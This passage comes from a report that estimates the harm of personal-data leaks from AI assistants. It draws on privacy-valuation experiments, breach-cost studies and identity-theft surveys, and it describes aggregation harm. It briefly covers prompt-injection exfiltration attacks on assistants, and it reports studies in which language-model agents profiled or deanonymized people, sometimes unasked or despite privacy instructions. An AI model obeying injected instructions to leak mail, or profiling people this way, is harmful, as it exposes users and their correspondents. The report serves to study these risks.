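| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

*Results from Zou.*

Users would thus pay nearly four times as much to keep people from reading their conversations as to keep the conversations out of training. Zou attributes this to users imagining an employer, a contractor or a government official reading their words. That may be right, but the plans specified only whether humans would review conversations. Some respondents may have pictured an indifferent contractor and others their boss, and these two harms should be valued very differently.

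The dollar amounts probably overstate what people would really pay. More than 80% of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The estimates also leave out choices in which a respondent refused both plans, so they describe people who were ready to buy something. Zou therefore treats the figures as relative valuations, not market prices. The ranking of the three promises is more reliable than the amounts, since exaggeration would tend to inflate all three.

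In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) told people that their data might leak and varied what they knew about the odds. This is closer to the leaks that security researchers demonstrated in Copilot and ChatGPT than human review or training is. The 610 participants shopped on an imaginary platform, where a standard basket of goods earned them 20 coins and a basket chosen by a personalised AI earned them 35. Fifty coins were worth $1. To use the AI, they had to submit personal data, which might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. A leak raised a later price by 30 coins, or $0.60.

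About half of the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30% (what economists call risk), while the others knew only that it was between 10% and 50% (ambiguity). Within each half, a control group submitted the same data but faced a lottery with the same odds and cost instead of a leak. Any difference between the leak groups and the lottery group would reflect a dislike of leaks beyond the money involved.

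Someone who cared only about average earnings would have had no reason to avoid the AI. At a 30% risk, using it earned 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, against 20 for the standard basket, and at a 50% risk the two were equal. About half of the people who knew the risk used the AI, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When the exact risk was unknown, 56% used it if they faced the lottery. Use fell to 42% when a leak would expose their preferences, such as their patience and attitude to risk, and to 34% when it would expose their gender, age and income range. The difference between 42% and 34% could be due to chance.

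A known 30% risk of a leak therefore did not measurably deter people, while an unknown risk centred on 30% did. Ambiguity mattered only when combined with a threat to privacy, since it made no difference to people who faced the lottery. However, with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 10-percentage-point effect of the known risk.

Erlei and colleagues also let participants bid for a label that would guarantee safe handling of their data in a second round. The label's monetary value was at most 15 coins. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and the rest bid 13.6. Participants who then learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by around three coins, or about six cents, while people who had lost the lottery did not. So a leak bothered people more than an equal loss by bad luck, but the difference in bids was small. The leak only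 revealed facts such as an age range to a pricing program, and participants knew beforehand that it could happen.

Users of real assistants face more ambiguity than Erlei's participants did, since most have never seen an estimate of the risk. If the experiment carries over to mailboxes, a company that published a credible leak rate might attract users even if the rate was not especially low. It would also mean that some people who refuse to connect their mail do so because they don't know the odds of a leak, and they may not put a high price on the mail itself.

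### Explanations of the privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is the gap between how much people say they value privacy and how little they do or pay to protect it. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) recounts an experiment in which nearly 90% of people said they were highly concerned about privacy and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. The low prices for privacy implied by such behaviour are right if the behaviour shows people's real preferences, but they understate how much people care if it is a mistake or a response to missing information.

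People's choices about privacy contradict one another. Half of the women at the mall turned down $2 for their privacy and a tenth would pay $2 for it, and at most one of these shares can reflect what such women think privacy is worth. Svirsky's participants likewise gave up their privacy for 50 cents when the consequences were hidden, though most would not openly sell it for $2.50. Many economists trust choices more than words, and some have concluded that most people do not value privacy much. These contradictions make that hard to accept as a general account, though it is plausible for trivial data, such as a record of buying a sandwich.

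Another explanation is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate effects. An assistant saves its user an hour today, while the harm from a leak lies in the future and may never come. People with this bias would make choices they later regret, and their behaviour would understate how much they value privacy when they think calmly.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove denies that there is a privacy paradox. In Cofone's summary, Solove argues that researchers have confused general attitudes with particular decisions. Someone who gives a shop their address in return for a discount has judged the risk of that one disclosure. The decision does not show what they think privacy is worth in general, or what they would want for the same address in another setting. This argument fits with contextual integrity, which also treats each flow of information separately.

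Cofone's own explanation is that people cannot know what a company will do with their data, who else will get it or what harm will follow, so they act on the benefit they can see. This uncertainty can also produce behaviour that looks like present bias. Suppose a person can have $100 now or $150 in a year, from a payer who may go bankrupt. There is a 50% chance that the payer will never fail, and a 50% chance that it has an 80% risk of failing each year. (The sums are Cofone's, but the odds are invented.) The $150 will arrive with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, which makes it worth $90 on average, so a person who cares only about the average takes the $100 now.

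If both payments move three months further into the future, the $100 is worth about $83 and the $150 about $85, so the same person now prefers to wait. A payer that survives the first three months is more likely to be sound, so the later part of the wait seems less risky than the beginning. The switch is a sensible response to an unknown risk, though an observer might attribute it to a lack of self-control.

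Cofone ran an online experiment with 357 Americans to find out which explanation is right. Each could choose a $5 Starbucks voucher with no conditions, or a $7 voucher for letting a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink. They could decide at once or wait a week for an email with more information about the website. Everyone received the voucher on the same later date. People who fear giving in to temptation should want to commit early, whereas people who lack information should want to wait for it. Cofone therefore charged one group $1 for waiting and another group $1 for deciding early.

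| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118 people) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Deciding early cost $1 (120 people) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

*Results from Cofone.*

Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation, because 14.4% paid to wait and 10% paid to commit themselves to privacy. But those percentages represent 17 and 12 people, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about three times in ten. Cofone acknowledges the small numbers and relies more on the shift in the third group, where the share who waited rose from 21.8% to 60.8%.

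That shift has a simpler explanation. In the third group, people who waited got a voucher worth $1 more, on the same date, for answering an email. The extra dollar gave them a reason to wait whether or not they wanted to know about the website. The comparison with the second group is also uneven. When there was no charge, 78% of people decided at once and could switch to waiting for a bonus, but only 22% were waiting and could be put off by a fee. The experiment counts somewhat against temptation, since few people paid to limit their own choices, although Cofone notes that people who don't realise they are tempted would not have paid either. The experiment provides little positive evidence for uncertainty.

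Uncertainty made people share less in Erlei and colleagues' study, which seems to contradict Cofone's account. The explanation may be that uncertainty deters people who are thinking about the danger but reassures those who aren't. Erlei's participants read that their data could leak and that the chance might be as high as 50%. Someone signing up for an ordinary service sees no such range and can easily assume that no warning means no risk. Hiding the consequences had a similar effect in Svirsky's study.

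For pricing leaks, Solove's argument is the most persuasive of these explanations, and it holds whether people hand data to a company because they are tempted, ill informed or indifferent. In each case, we can't infer what they would accept from someone else from the price they accept from the company.

### Can any of these prices stand for the harm of a leak?

None of these experiments can measure the harm of an exfiltration. Their buyers were researchers, shops, app makers and AI companies, which have little interest in any one person and usually have some reputation to lose. An attacker may want to hurt or rob a particular person. If a woman sells her purchase data to a university for $2, that price doesn't show what she would need before letting a violent former husband see it.

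A woman with the identified card could also control what she was selling, because she had not yet made her purchases at the mall. She could use the card for groceries and pay cash for anything private. The owner of a mailbox, by contrast, cannot change emails that are already written. Few owners could list what is in their mail, so even an honest price for it would be a guess.

The experiments are also least informative about the people who would lose most. A woman who refused $2 might have accepted $3 or refused $3,000, and the results would count her the same way. Svirsky's offers stopped at $5. A median such as Winegar and Sunstein's $80 would not change if the most worried tenth of respondents had each asked for a million dollars. These methods will therefore miss most of the harm from leaks if it falls mainly on a few people.

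A payment for protection is also hard to convert into the harm of one leak, because we don't know how likely the user thought a leak was. Zou's $11.20 a month comes to about $134 a year. Suppose a user paid this sum for complete protection against leaks. Dividing it by the yearly chance of a leak gives the severity that would justify the payment. This is about $1,900 with the 7% chance for a targeted user in the earlier example, and about $1.9 million with the 0.007% chance for a user picked at random.

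Some of the numbers are still usable for narrower purposes. Zou's $11.20 is a reasonable starting point for leaks in which the provider's employees read conversations without good reason and do nothing further with them. It would need to be raised because it measures willingness to pay (WTP) for privacy that people already had a right to, and lowered because it comes from a survey in which nobody paid. Both corrections are large and they work in opposite directions, so the evidence supports little more precision than a range from a few dollars to $80 per month of exposure.

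People's rankings of different kinds of data are more reliable than the prices they put on them. People in several countries ranked financial data among the most valuable, Americans asked a higher price for health data than for demographic data, and Zou's respondents would pay about 60% more to avoid human review when the task was highly sensitive. A risk assessor could use such rankings to decide which folders an assistant should not open without asking. Victims' actual losses in past breaches are better evidence of how much harm an attacker does with the contents.

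## What do data breaches cost companies and victims?

The average data breach in the year to February 2026 cost the breached company $4.99 million. Half of the Americans who lost money to identity theft in 2021 lost $200 or less. The company figure leaves out most of what happens to the people whose data got out, and the victim figure leaves out fear, embarrassment and wasted time. Researchers have measured some of these other harms but can rarely connect them to a particular leak.

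### What companies pay

The best-known estimate of what a breach costs a company comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), which gives a global average of $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the yearly study, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. The sample was 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). IBM sells security products, so it benefits from a high figure.

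The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), explains the method in detail. Ponemon's researchers held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations with people who knew about the breach first-hand, such as chief executives, heads of finance and security managers. To protect confidentiality, interviewees marked each cost on a number line instead of giving an exact sum. The researchers then added up four kinds of cost, which came to $4.44 million on average.

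| Kind of cost | Average per breach | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | $1.47 million | Investigators, audits, crisis management |
| Lost business | $1.38 million | Downtime, departing customers, damaged reputation |
| Post-breach response | $1.20 million | Help desks, credit monitoring, lawyers, fines |
| Notification | $0.39 million | Letters and calls to the people affected, dealings with regulators |

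*Costs in the 2025 edition, from IBM.*

These sums are estimates by people who may not know every cost, and the organisations that took part may differ from those that declined. IBM warns that its sampling was not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. Ponemon also left out very small and very large breaches, and every breach in the 2025 edition exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records.

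Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, found a much lower cost by using recorded losses instead of interviews. Romanosky analysed more than 12,000 incidents between 2005 and 2015 from the files of Advisen, an insurance analytics firm (Anderson, *New Study Casts Doubt on Data Breach Cost Estimates*). A typical incident cost less than $200,000 (Protiviti, *How Expensive Are Cybersecurity Attacks and Data Breaches?*, 2016), while Ponemon's average at the time was about $4 million.

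The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a typical incident costs far less than the mean. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), sponsored by the US government's cybersecurity agency, analysed a later version of the Advisen database with more than 150,000 incidents. Between 2015 and 2024 the median recorded loss was $603,000, but a few enormous losses raised the mean to $14 million. Cyentia's mean is well above IBM's and its median well below, as expected from data that include the very small and very large breaches that Ponemon leaves out.

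Recorded losses are also incomplete. They are mostly direct costs that appear in court papers, company filings and breach disclosures, so Cyentia considers its figures conservative. Small incidents whose costs never became public are presumably missing, which would make the typical loss look larger than it is. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses insurance claims instead, but these include only losses that a policy covers.

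Costs also depend heavily on the type of incident. By 2024, the median ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment, cost $3.2 million in Cyentia's data. The median for accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders was $6,900. IBM's average is therefore a plausible order of magnitude for a ransomware attack, but much too high for an email sent to the wrong address.

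### The cost-per-record shortcut

Analysts often estimate the loss from a breach by multiplying the number of exposed records by a fixed cost per record, such as IBM's 2025 figure of $160 for a customer's identifiable data. This method gives the wrong answer for breaches of almost any size.

An earlier Cyentia study, summarised in Help Net Security's *Over 60% of the Fortune 1000 had at least one public breach*, found that multiplying the number of records by a flat cost per record overestimated actual losses by $1.7 trillion. At $160 per record, the estimate for a breach of 100 million records would be $16 billion, but Cyentia found only a better than even chance that such a breach would cost $10 million or more.

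For small breaches, the per-record shortcut can instead underestimate the loss. A thousand records at $160 each come to $160,000. Cyentia put the chance that a breach of this size would cost more than $10 million at 6%, which may be too high if small breaches are recorded mainly when they turn out to be expensive. A 6% chance alone would add at least 0.06 × $10 million, or $600,000, to the average loss, nearly four times the shortcut's answer. The shortcut gives too low a figure partly because a company needs investigators and lawyers whether it has lost a thousand records or a million.

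IBM advises against applying its per-record cost to breaches of millions of records. The figure is also unsuitable for a single mailbox, because nobody has settled how many records a mailbox contains. At $160 per record, the loss is $160 if only the owner counts as a record, but about $80,000 if each of 500 correspondents counts too.

### Why company costs are a poor guide to harm

IBM counts money spent on victims mainly under post-breach response, which made up 27% of the total cost in 2025. That category also includes lawyers and regulatory fines, so the help and discounts victims received were worth less than that. Lost business is a cost to the company but not entirely to society, since some departing customers take their money to a competitor.

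The average also varies for reasons that have little to do with victims' suffering. A breach cost $10.22 million in the United States and $1.22 million in Brazil. American fines and investigation costs are higher, but an American whose medical record leaks is not hurt eight times as badly as a Brazilian. IBM puts the cost at $115 per record of anonymised customer data and $160 per record of data that identify someone. The comparison is rough, because one breach can involve both kinds, but most of the company's expense apparently arises even when the data do not identify anybody.

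Some of the most serious leaks are among the least expensive for the company. Staff at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, read almost 560 breach reports from three weeks in 2022 for an internal report, *Identifying the harms and impact of a personal data breach* (2024). They examined the 98 that affected people at particular risk. In about a third of these, an organisation had emailed or posted data to the wrong recipient. One local authority emailed sensitive information to a child's birth mother, and the birth father then threatened to kidnap the child from its adoptive parents.

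The ICO's staff saw a high risk of harm in more than 70% of these cases, while the organisations responsible saw a high risk in only 40%. The staff judged risk from paperwork and had deliberately selected vulnerable people, so the 70% figure does not apply to breaches in general. But the organisations assessed the same cases, so either they did not know enough about the people in their files or they were reluctant to assume the worst.

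Companies have limited reason to find out what a breach costs its victims. Romanosky told Security Magazine that a breach may be bad for the victim but "doesn't change the behavior or strategy of a company". The risk of a lawsuit changes this somewhat. *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Privacy* (Jin, 2019) cites a study by Romanosky and colleagues, which found that the odds of a company being sued were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm. Victims who are frightened or humiliated but have lost no money therefore add less to the company's expected costs.

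### What identity theft costs its victims

*Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) gives the most detailed official figures on victims, based on a survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. The survey defines identity theft as misusing a person's existing account, opening a new account in their name, or using their details for other fraud. An estimated 23.9 million people, about 9% of US residents aged 16 or over, had been victims in the year before the survey.

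About 59% of victims lost money. Their mean loss was $1,160, nearly six times the median of $200. Losses totaled $16.4 billion, or about $685 per victim, including those who lost nothing. Banks, card companies and insurers refunded much of this. Only 12% of victims were still out of pocket from their latest incident when surveyed. Their average out-of-pocket loss was $790, or about $100 across all victims.

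The 86% of victims who had resolved their financial problems had spent an average of four hours doing so, with a median of one hour, while the rest had already spent an average of nine hours. When someone has filed a false tax return in a taxpayer's name, the American tax authority takes an average of 20 months to process the victim's claim. FedScoop's *IRS mired in backlog of identity theft cases, report finds* (2026) describes the "financial hardship for taxpayers" that the delay causes.

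Ten percent of victims found the experience severely distressing, 24% found it moderately distressing, and 20% did not find it distressing at all. Severe distress was much more common in cases that took longer to resolve, affecting 4% of victims who resolved matters within a day and 20% of those who needed one to three months. Delay probably causes some of this distress, but the worst frauds also take the longest to resolve.

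| Type of identity theft | Lost money | Mean loss | Median loss | Severely distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 78.3% | $620 | $200 | 5.4% |
| Bank account | 83.4% | $680 | $200 | 10.7% |
| Email or social media account | 9.0% | $2,730 | $200 | 7.9% |
| New account opened in victim's name | 30.5% | $3,360 | $1,000 | 17.5% |
| Other misuse of personal information | 18.7% | $2,680 | $1,100 | 13.1% |

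*Most recent incident, from Harrell and Thompson. Mean and median losses are for victims who lost money.*

The email and social media row is the closest to a leaked inbox. More than 90% of these victims lost no money, yet severe distress was more common among them than among victims of credit-card fraud. Those who did lose money lost over four times as much on average as credit-card victims. However, the survey counts only misuse that the victim noticed, so it would miss a thief who quietly copied someone's mail and did nothing else.

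A thief who has read someone's mail can also use it to write a convincing scam. Jin points out that fraudulent messages work better when they contain details that only family and friends should know, and that the work of tailoring each message used to limit such fraud. Language models have removed most of that work. The Identity Theft Resource Center (2026), an American organisation that helps victims, reports that scams cause more trauma than traditional identity theft and lead to acute emotional crises and life-changing financial losses.

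### Harm without a financial loss

British data cover breaches of every kind, including those that never led to fraud. The polling firm Savanta surveyed 8,019 adults online for the ICO's *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025). It found that 56% had experienced a data breach, and 71% of those said it had affected them. The most common effects were the time and effort of dealing with it (35%) and a loss of trust (35%).

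The survey's main text gives the share who suffered emotional distress as 30%, but its summary gives 35%. The ICO's *Organisations need to do more to help people affected by data breaches* (2024), published a year earlier, also gave 30%. By then, nearly 30 million people had had data lost or stolen.

Savanta also asked people who had felt an effect to describe it in their own words, and about 27% described psychological harm and 10% financial harm. An estimate based only on stolen money would therefore miss the more common kind of harm. Some of the psychological harm was slight, such as brief annoyance. Among respondents classed as vulnerable, 76% reported some effect, compared with 67% of others.

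### Tracing a loss to a leak

Pricing a leak requires knowing which losses it caused, and victims seldom know. In the American survey, only 21% of victims knew how the offender had obtained their information, and 16% of those said it came from the files of an employer, an office or a company. So only about 3.5% of all victims identified an organisation's files as the source.

Jin explains that a person may have given the same details to hundreds of sellers and has no way to follow each copy. Criminals can also combine data stolen from different places. In 2015, they got into about 100,000 taxpayers' accounts at the American tax authority by answering security questions. They already had the Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses, probably from earlier breaches elsewhere. Jin also cites a study in which 7% to 25% of passwords exposed elsewhere matched the victim's Google account.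 So if private emails turned up online, the user's assistant might have leaked them, or someone might have logged in with an exposed password.

Even when a leak causes a lot of fraud, it may be impossible to attribute any one case to it. In a hypothetical example, a leak exposes 100,000 people, 9,000 of whom would have suffered identity theft that year anyway. If 10,000 suffer it, the leak caused about 1,000 of the cases. But the chance that the leak caused any given victim's case is only one in ten, so no victim could show that it was the likely cause.

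Leaks from a mailbox are easier to trace than leaks from a customer table. Thousands of databases hold a person's birth date, but perhaps four people have a copy of the letter in which she told her sister about an affair. If a blackmailer quotes the letter, it could have come from only a few places, though the sister may not know that an assistant had access to it.

### Comparisons between groups

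Researchers can avoid the tracing problem by comparing groups, such as people who have and have not learned of a breach involving an organisation that held their data. According to NCJA's *Bureau of Justice Statistics Releases Identity Theft Data*, 24% of identity-theft victims in 2021 had learned of such a breach in the past year, compared with 11% of other people. Given an overall identity-theft rate of 9%, about 18% of people who had learned of a breach were victims, compared with 8% of those who had not.

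If the breaches caused the entire 10-percentage-point difference, and each extra victim lost the average $685, the expected loss would be about $70 per person notified. This estimate is probably too high, because people with many accounts receive more notices and also give thieves more targets. But the comparison group includes people whose data leaked and who were never notified, which makes the difference look smaller than it is.

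A better design uses a change that people did not choose. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used the different times at which American states passed breach disclosure laws. Jin reports that these laws reduced identity theft due to breaches by 6.1% on average. People who receive a notice can cancel cards or block new credit in their name, and companies that must disclose breaches may take more care. The effect is small, so most of the harm evidently happens despite the notice. The estimate also covers only the effect of disclosure, not the total cost of a breach.

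The economists Vyacheslav Mikhed and Michael Vogan studied a large 2012 data breach at South Carolina's tax agency. They found that some of the people exposed protected themselves by checking their credit files or blocking access to them. Otherwise, these consumers kept using their credit cards as before and did not switch lenders. Credit data can show these precautions, but not how much people worried.

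Some of the cost falls on companies that had nothing to do with the leak. Jin cites work by Telang and Somanchi, who found that customers of an American bank were 3 percentage points more likely to leave within six months of a fraudulent transaction. The thief may have obtained the customers' details from a shop or a hospital, which would have paid nothing.

### Putting a price on distress

Governments already price emotional harm when they estimate what crime costs. The UK Home Office, in its work on the economic and social costs of crime, treats the fear or depression that follows an offence as a temporary loss of health. The unit is the quality-adjusted life year, which is one year in full health. A year in a state that people consider 10% worse than full health counts as 0.9. Researchers obtain such weights by asking, for instance, how much lifespan people would give up to be free of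 a condition. The calculation is:

cost of distress = chance of distress × share of health lost × duration in years × value of a healthy year

British government appraisals value a year in full health at about £70,000, based on what people would pay for better health. The ICO's survey gives 30% as the chance of distress after a breach. The survey doesn't give the other two inputs, so this example assumes that distress removes a tenth of a person's health and lasts two weeks:

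0.30 × 0.10 × (2 ÷ 52) × £70,000 ≈ £81

The average person in a breach would thus suffer about £81 worth of distress, and each distressed person about £270 worth. If the distress lasted a year instead, these figures would be £2,100 and £7,000. Duration therefore affects these estimates more than anything the surveys measured. Harrell and Thompson report how severe victims' distress was, but not how long it lasted.

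The method is still better than an estimate based on stolen money, which counts distress as zero. But it suits anxiety and depression better than other consequences. For example, a man may remain in perfect health after his brother reads a leaked email and stops speaking to him. The method also treats 1,000 people upset for a day as equivalent to one person equally upset for 1,000 days, though many would consider the second much worse.

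### From a customer database to an inbox

A company that runs an AI assistant that leaks personal data would face all four of IBM's kinds of cost, because it would have to investigate, notify users, answer complaints and win back customers. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 sample reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. But IBM's averages come from breaches of thousands of records, and an attacker who uses prompt injection may steal data from only a few mailboxes.

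The survey figures allow a rough estimate of what ordinary criminal misuse of a mailbox costs users, assuming an hour of their time is worth $30 and £1 is worth $1.30.

| Part of the harm | Calculation | Average per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money and related costs | 9% × $2,730 | $246 |
| Time | 3.8 hours × $30 | $114 |
| Distress for two weeks | £81 × 1.30 | $105 |
| Total | | $465 |

*Money and time from Harrell and Thompson's figures for email and social media accounts; distress from the calculation above.*

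The total is about $3,100 if the distress lasts a year. Both figures are too high for a leak that nobody exploits, so the true average across all leaks may be lower. But $465 is probably much too low for a leak in which an attacker reads the mail with a purpose.

Ordinary data thieves mostly want money, and banks have become good at limiting the damage. Banks can refund a fraudulent payment and replace a card within days, but nobody can undo the leak of a diagnosis or a letter to a divorce lawyer. A thief with a table of card numbers also has no reason to prefer one row to another, whereas an attacker can make an assistant search for the most sensitive item, as in EchoLeak.

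The estimate also covers only the mailbox's owner. Companies send breach notices to their customers, and the owner's correspondents usually aren't customers. A friend whose miscarriage is mentioned in an old email would probably receive no warning, and so could not take the modest precautions that disclosure laws make possible.

Accidental leaks are the hardest to price from this evidence. They are among the cheapest incidents for companies and rarely involve a thief, so they barely affect the figures for corporate costs or identity theft. Yet an assistant that puts a medical detail in a calendar invitation makes much the same mistake as the organisations in the ICO's files that wrote to the wrong person. The recipient often knows the person concerned, and can do harm with a single sentence that a stranger would have ignored.

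## Why can a whole inbox do more harm than its messages taken singly?

Someone who reads a whole inbox can work out things that no single message states. A dentist's reminder gives the town, a birthday greeting gives the birthday, and a pharmacy receipt gives the drug. Aggregation harm is harm that arises because pieces of data reveal more together than they do separately, and pricing each message on its own leaves it out. But leaks can overlap, and data that criminals already have may do little new harm when it leaks again.

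### Aggregation harm

The idea of aggregation comes from the legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy, first published in 2006. Solove defines it as "the gathering together of information about a person" (quoted in Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*). In *Against Privacy Essentialism*, Solove (2026) restates the taxonomy as sixteen types of problem in four groups: information collection, information processing, information dissemination and invasions. Aggregation is a type of processing, so it can do harm even when nobody collects or publishes anything new.

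In an essay quoted in Techdirt's *Privacy Is Not Secrecy* (2011), Solove imagines someone who buys a book about cancer and then a wig. Buying the book shows only an interest in the disease, and people buy wigs for many reasons, but anyone who knows of both purchases can infer that the buyer has cancer and is having chemotherapy.

Formally, let *H*(*S*) be the harm, in money, that a person suffers if someone learns the set of facts *S*. For two sets of facts *A* and *B*, with *A* ∪ *B* meaning both together, aggregation harm occurs when:

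*H*(*A* ∪ *B*) > *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*)

Suppose the buyer's manager learns of both purchases and quietly gives a promotion worth $20,000 to someone else. Learning of only one purchase would have led to no harm, so the right side of the formula is zero and the left side is $20,000. An assessor who priced the two facts separately would miss the entire loss.

Two messages can together reveal something that neither reveals alone, and a set of *n* messages contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. The attack on the Superhuman email program that sent out parts of 40 emails at once exposed about 780 pairs. A mailbox of 50,000 messages contains 1.25 billion. If one pair in a million revealed something new, the 40 emails would almost certainly contain no such pair and the mailbox would contain about 1,250. Many of those pairs would reveal the same fact, so the number of separate secrets would be much smaller,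 but it would still grow faster than the number of messages.

Legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo object that Solove's taxonomy has no clear boundary and lets almost any harm involving information count as a privacy harm. Solove replies that narrower definitions have led courts to overlook real injuries. The dispute matters little for setting a price, since the promotion is worth $20,000 whether or not a court calls its loss a privacy harm.

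### Identifying one person among eight billion

The effect is clearest in identification because it can be calculated there. One bit of information halves the number of people a description could fit. Halving eight billion people 33 times leaves about one, so it takes about 33 bits to single out one person. A clue that fits a share *s* of the population gives log₂(1 ÷ *s*) bits.

| Clue | Share of people it fits | Bits | People left if this is all one knows |
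|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 4 billion |
| Full date of birth | 1 in 30,000 | 14.9 | 270,000 |
| Home town of 50,000 people | 1 in 160,000 | 17.3 | 50,000 |
| All three | 1 in 9.6 billion | 33.2 | about 1 |

*Assuming that birth dates are spread evenly over about 82 years and that the clues are independent.*

Harm does not grow in proportion to the bits of information leaked. Someone who knows only an anonymous patient's sex and home town still has 25,000 candidates. Adding the date of birth, which by itself fits 270,000 people worldwide, reduces the candidates to roughly one.

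Town, sex and date of birth may not be enough to identify the patient. In a town of 50,000, an average of 0.83 other people would share the patient's sex and date of birth, and the chance that nobody does is about 44%. One more detail, such as a first name or an occupation, would usually identify them. In smaller places, the first three details are often enough. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex could single out 87% of Americans, and most ZIP codes have far fewer than 50,000 residents.

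These clues can help an attacker identify people whom the messages mention without naming, such as "my neighbour who's in rehab". The attacker seldom needs them to identify the mailbox's owner, whose name is on nearly every message, but can use them to connect the owner to accounts elsewhere that the owner meant to keep anonymous.

### Inference and profiling by language models

Combining clues used to require either data already arranged in tables or hours of work by a skilled investigator. In 2023, as Lermen and colleagues recount, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats one of the examples. The writer doesn't state an age, sex or city, but complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work, mentions the price of a size 34D, and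 remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are a peculiarity of driving in Melbourne, the bra size suggests a woman, and the series first ran in the early 1990s, so the writer is probably a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50.

Chen and colleagues then built an agent that combines clues from many sources. It starts with a person's name and employer or university, searches the web, checks that each page is about the right person, and keeps a list of facts. It uses each new fact to plan further searches and looks for conclusions that no single page contains. They tried it on 30 researchers who had consented, and asked human experts to do the same job.

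| | Facts found per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

*Results from Chen and colleagues.*

The agent cost less than $3 per person. Researchers have unusually full records online, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers from varied occupations, using GPT-4.1. The agent found about 68 facts about each volunteer in six minutes, and they confirmed 92% of the facts. Both samples are small, and both models date from 2025, so current models can presumably do better. The errors can also hurt people. A profile of 96 facts that is 93% correct contains about seven false ones, and a reader can't tell which ones.

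One volunteer had posted pictures from cafés near work in one city, weekend pictures from another, and reviews of expensive restaurants in both. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and the volunteer's likely wealth, none of which any single post revealed. In a separate survey, 60 people rated conclusions drawn from several sources as significantly more invasive than those drawn from one, although they disagreed widely about whether looking up public information was invasive at all.

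Language models can also identify the author of an anonymous text. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of what each had written. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and when it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The success rate would be lower for people trying to stay anonymous, because they are harder to find than people who link their accounts publicly.

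Another of their experiments measured how much each extra clue helps to link a person's posts. They split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets and had language models match the sets using only the films each user discussed. With one match in ten allowed to be wrong, the models matched 3.1% of users whose two sets had a single film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. If each shared film had given an independent 3.1% chance of a match, ten films would have matched only 27%. The gap could mean that films reveal more in combination, but it could also arise because the top group includes people with far more than ten films in common. An average of about 21 would be enough to explain it.

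The newest test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026), used 822 generated interviews of about 800 words each, based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. The five best model configurations named 47% to 48% of the subjects. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews whose subjects models had identified. At least one model still identified 85.3% of them.

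These people had publicised themselves, and identifying people from real interviews was much harder. Wen and Li could verify only 43 identifications (3.4%) among 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published without names. That rate is probably a better guide for someone with little about them online, but an inbox contains far more clues than a short interview about work.

An assistant may identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Claude 4.5 linked anonymous traces to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while carrying out a harmless task. In Wen and Li's test, instructions to protect privacy cut the success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the model had already found it through its searches. A fault or an attack that exposed the model's working notes would also reveal the name.

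The cost of reading has fallen just as far. Suppose a mailbox holds 50,000 messages of 200 words each, or ten million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 hours, roughly four months of full-time work. A language model could process it all for about $8, at the $0.63 per million tokens (word fragments) that Chen and colleagues give as the input price for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tedium of reading old mail no longer protects most of it from people without a strong interest in its owner.

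An outsider may be able to learn private facts about a user without reading any messages. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, recovered such facts from the choices an assistant made over several ordinary requests. For example, if an assistant picks vegetarian restaurants and later vegetarian catering when nobody has mentioned diet, it has probably revealed something about the user's diet.

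### Harm from a chain of harmless steps

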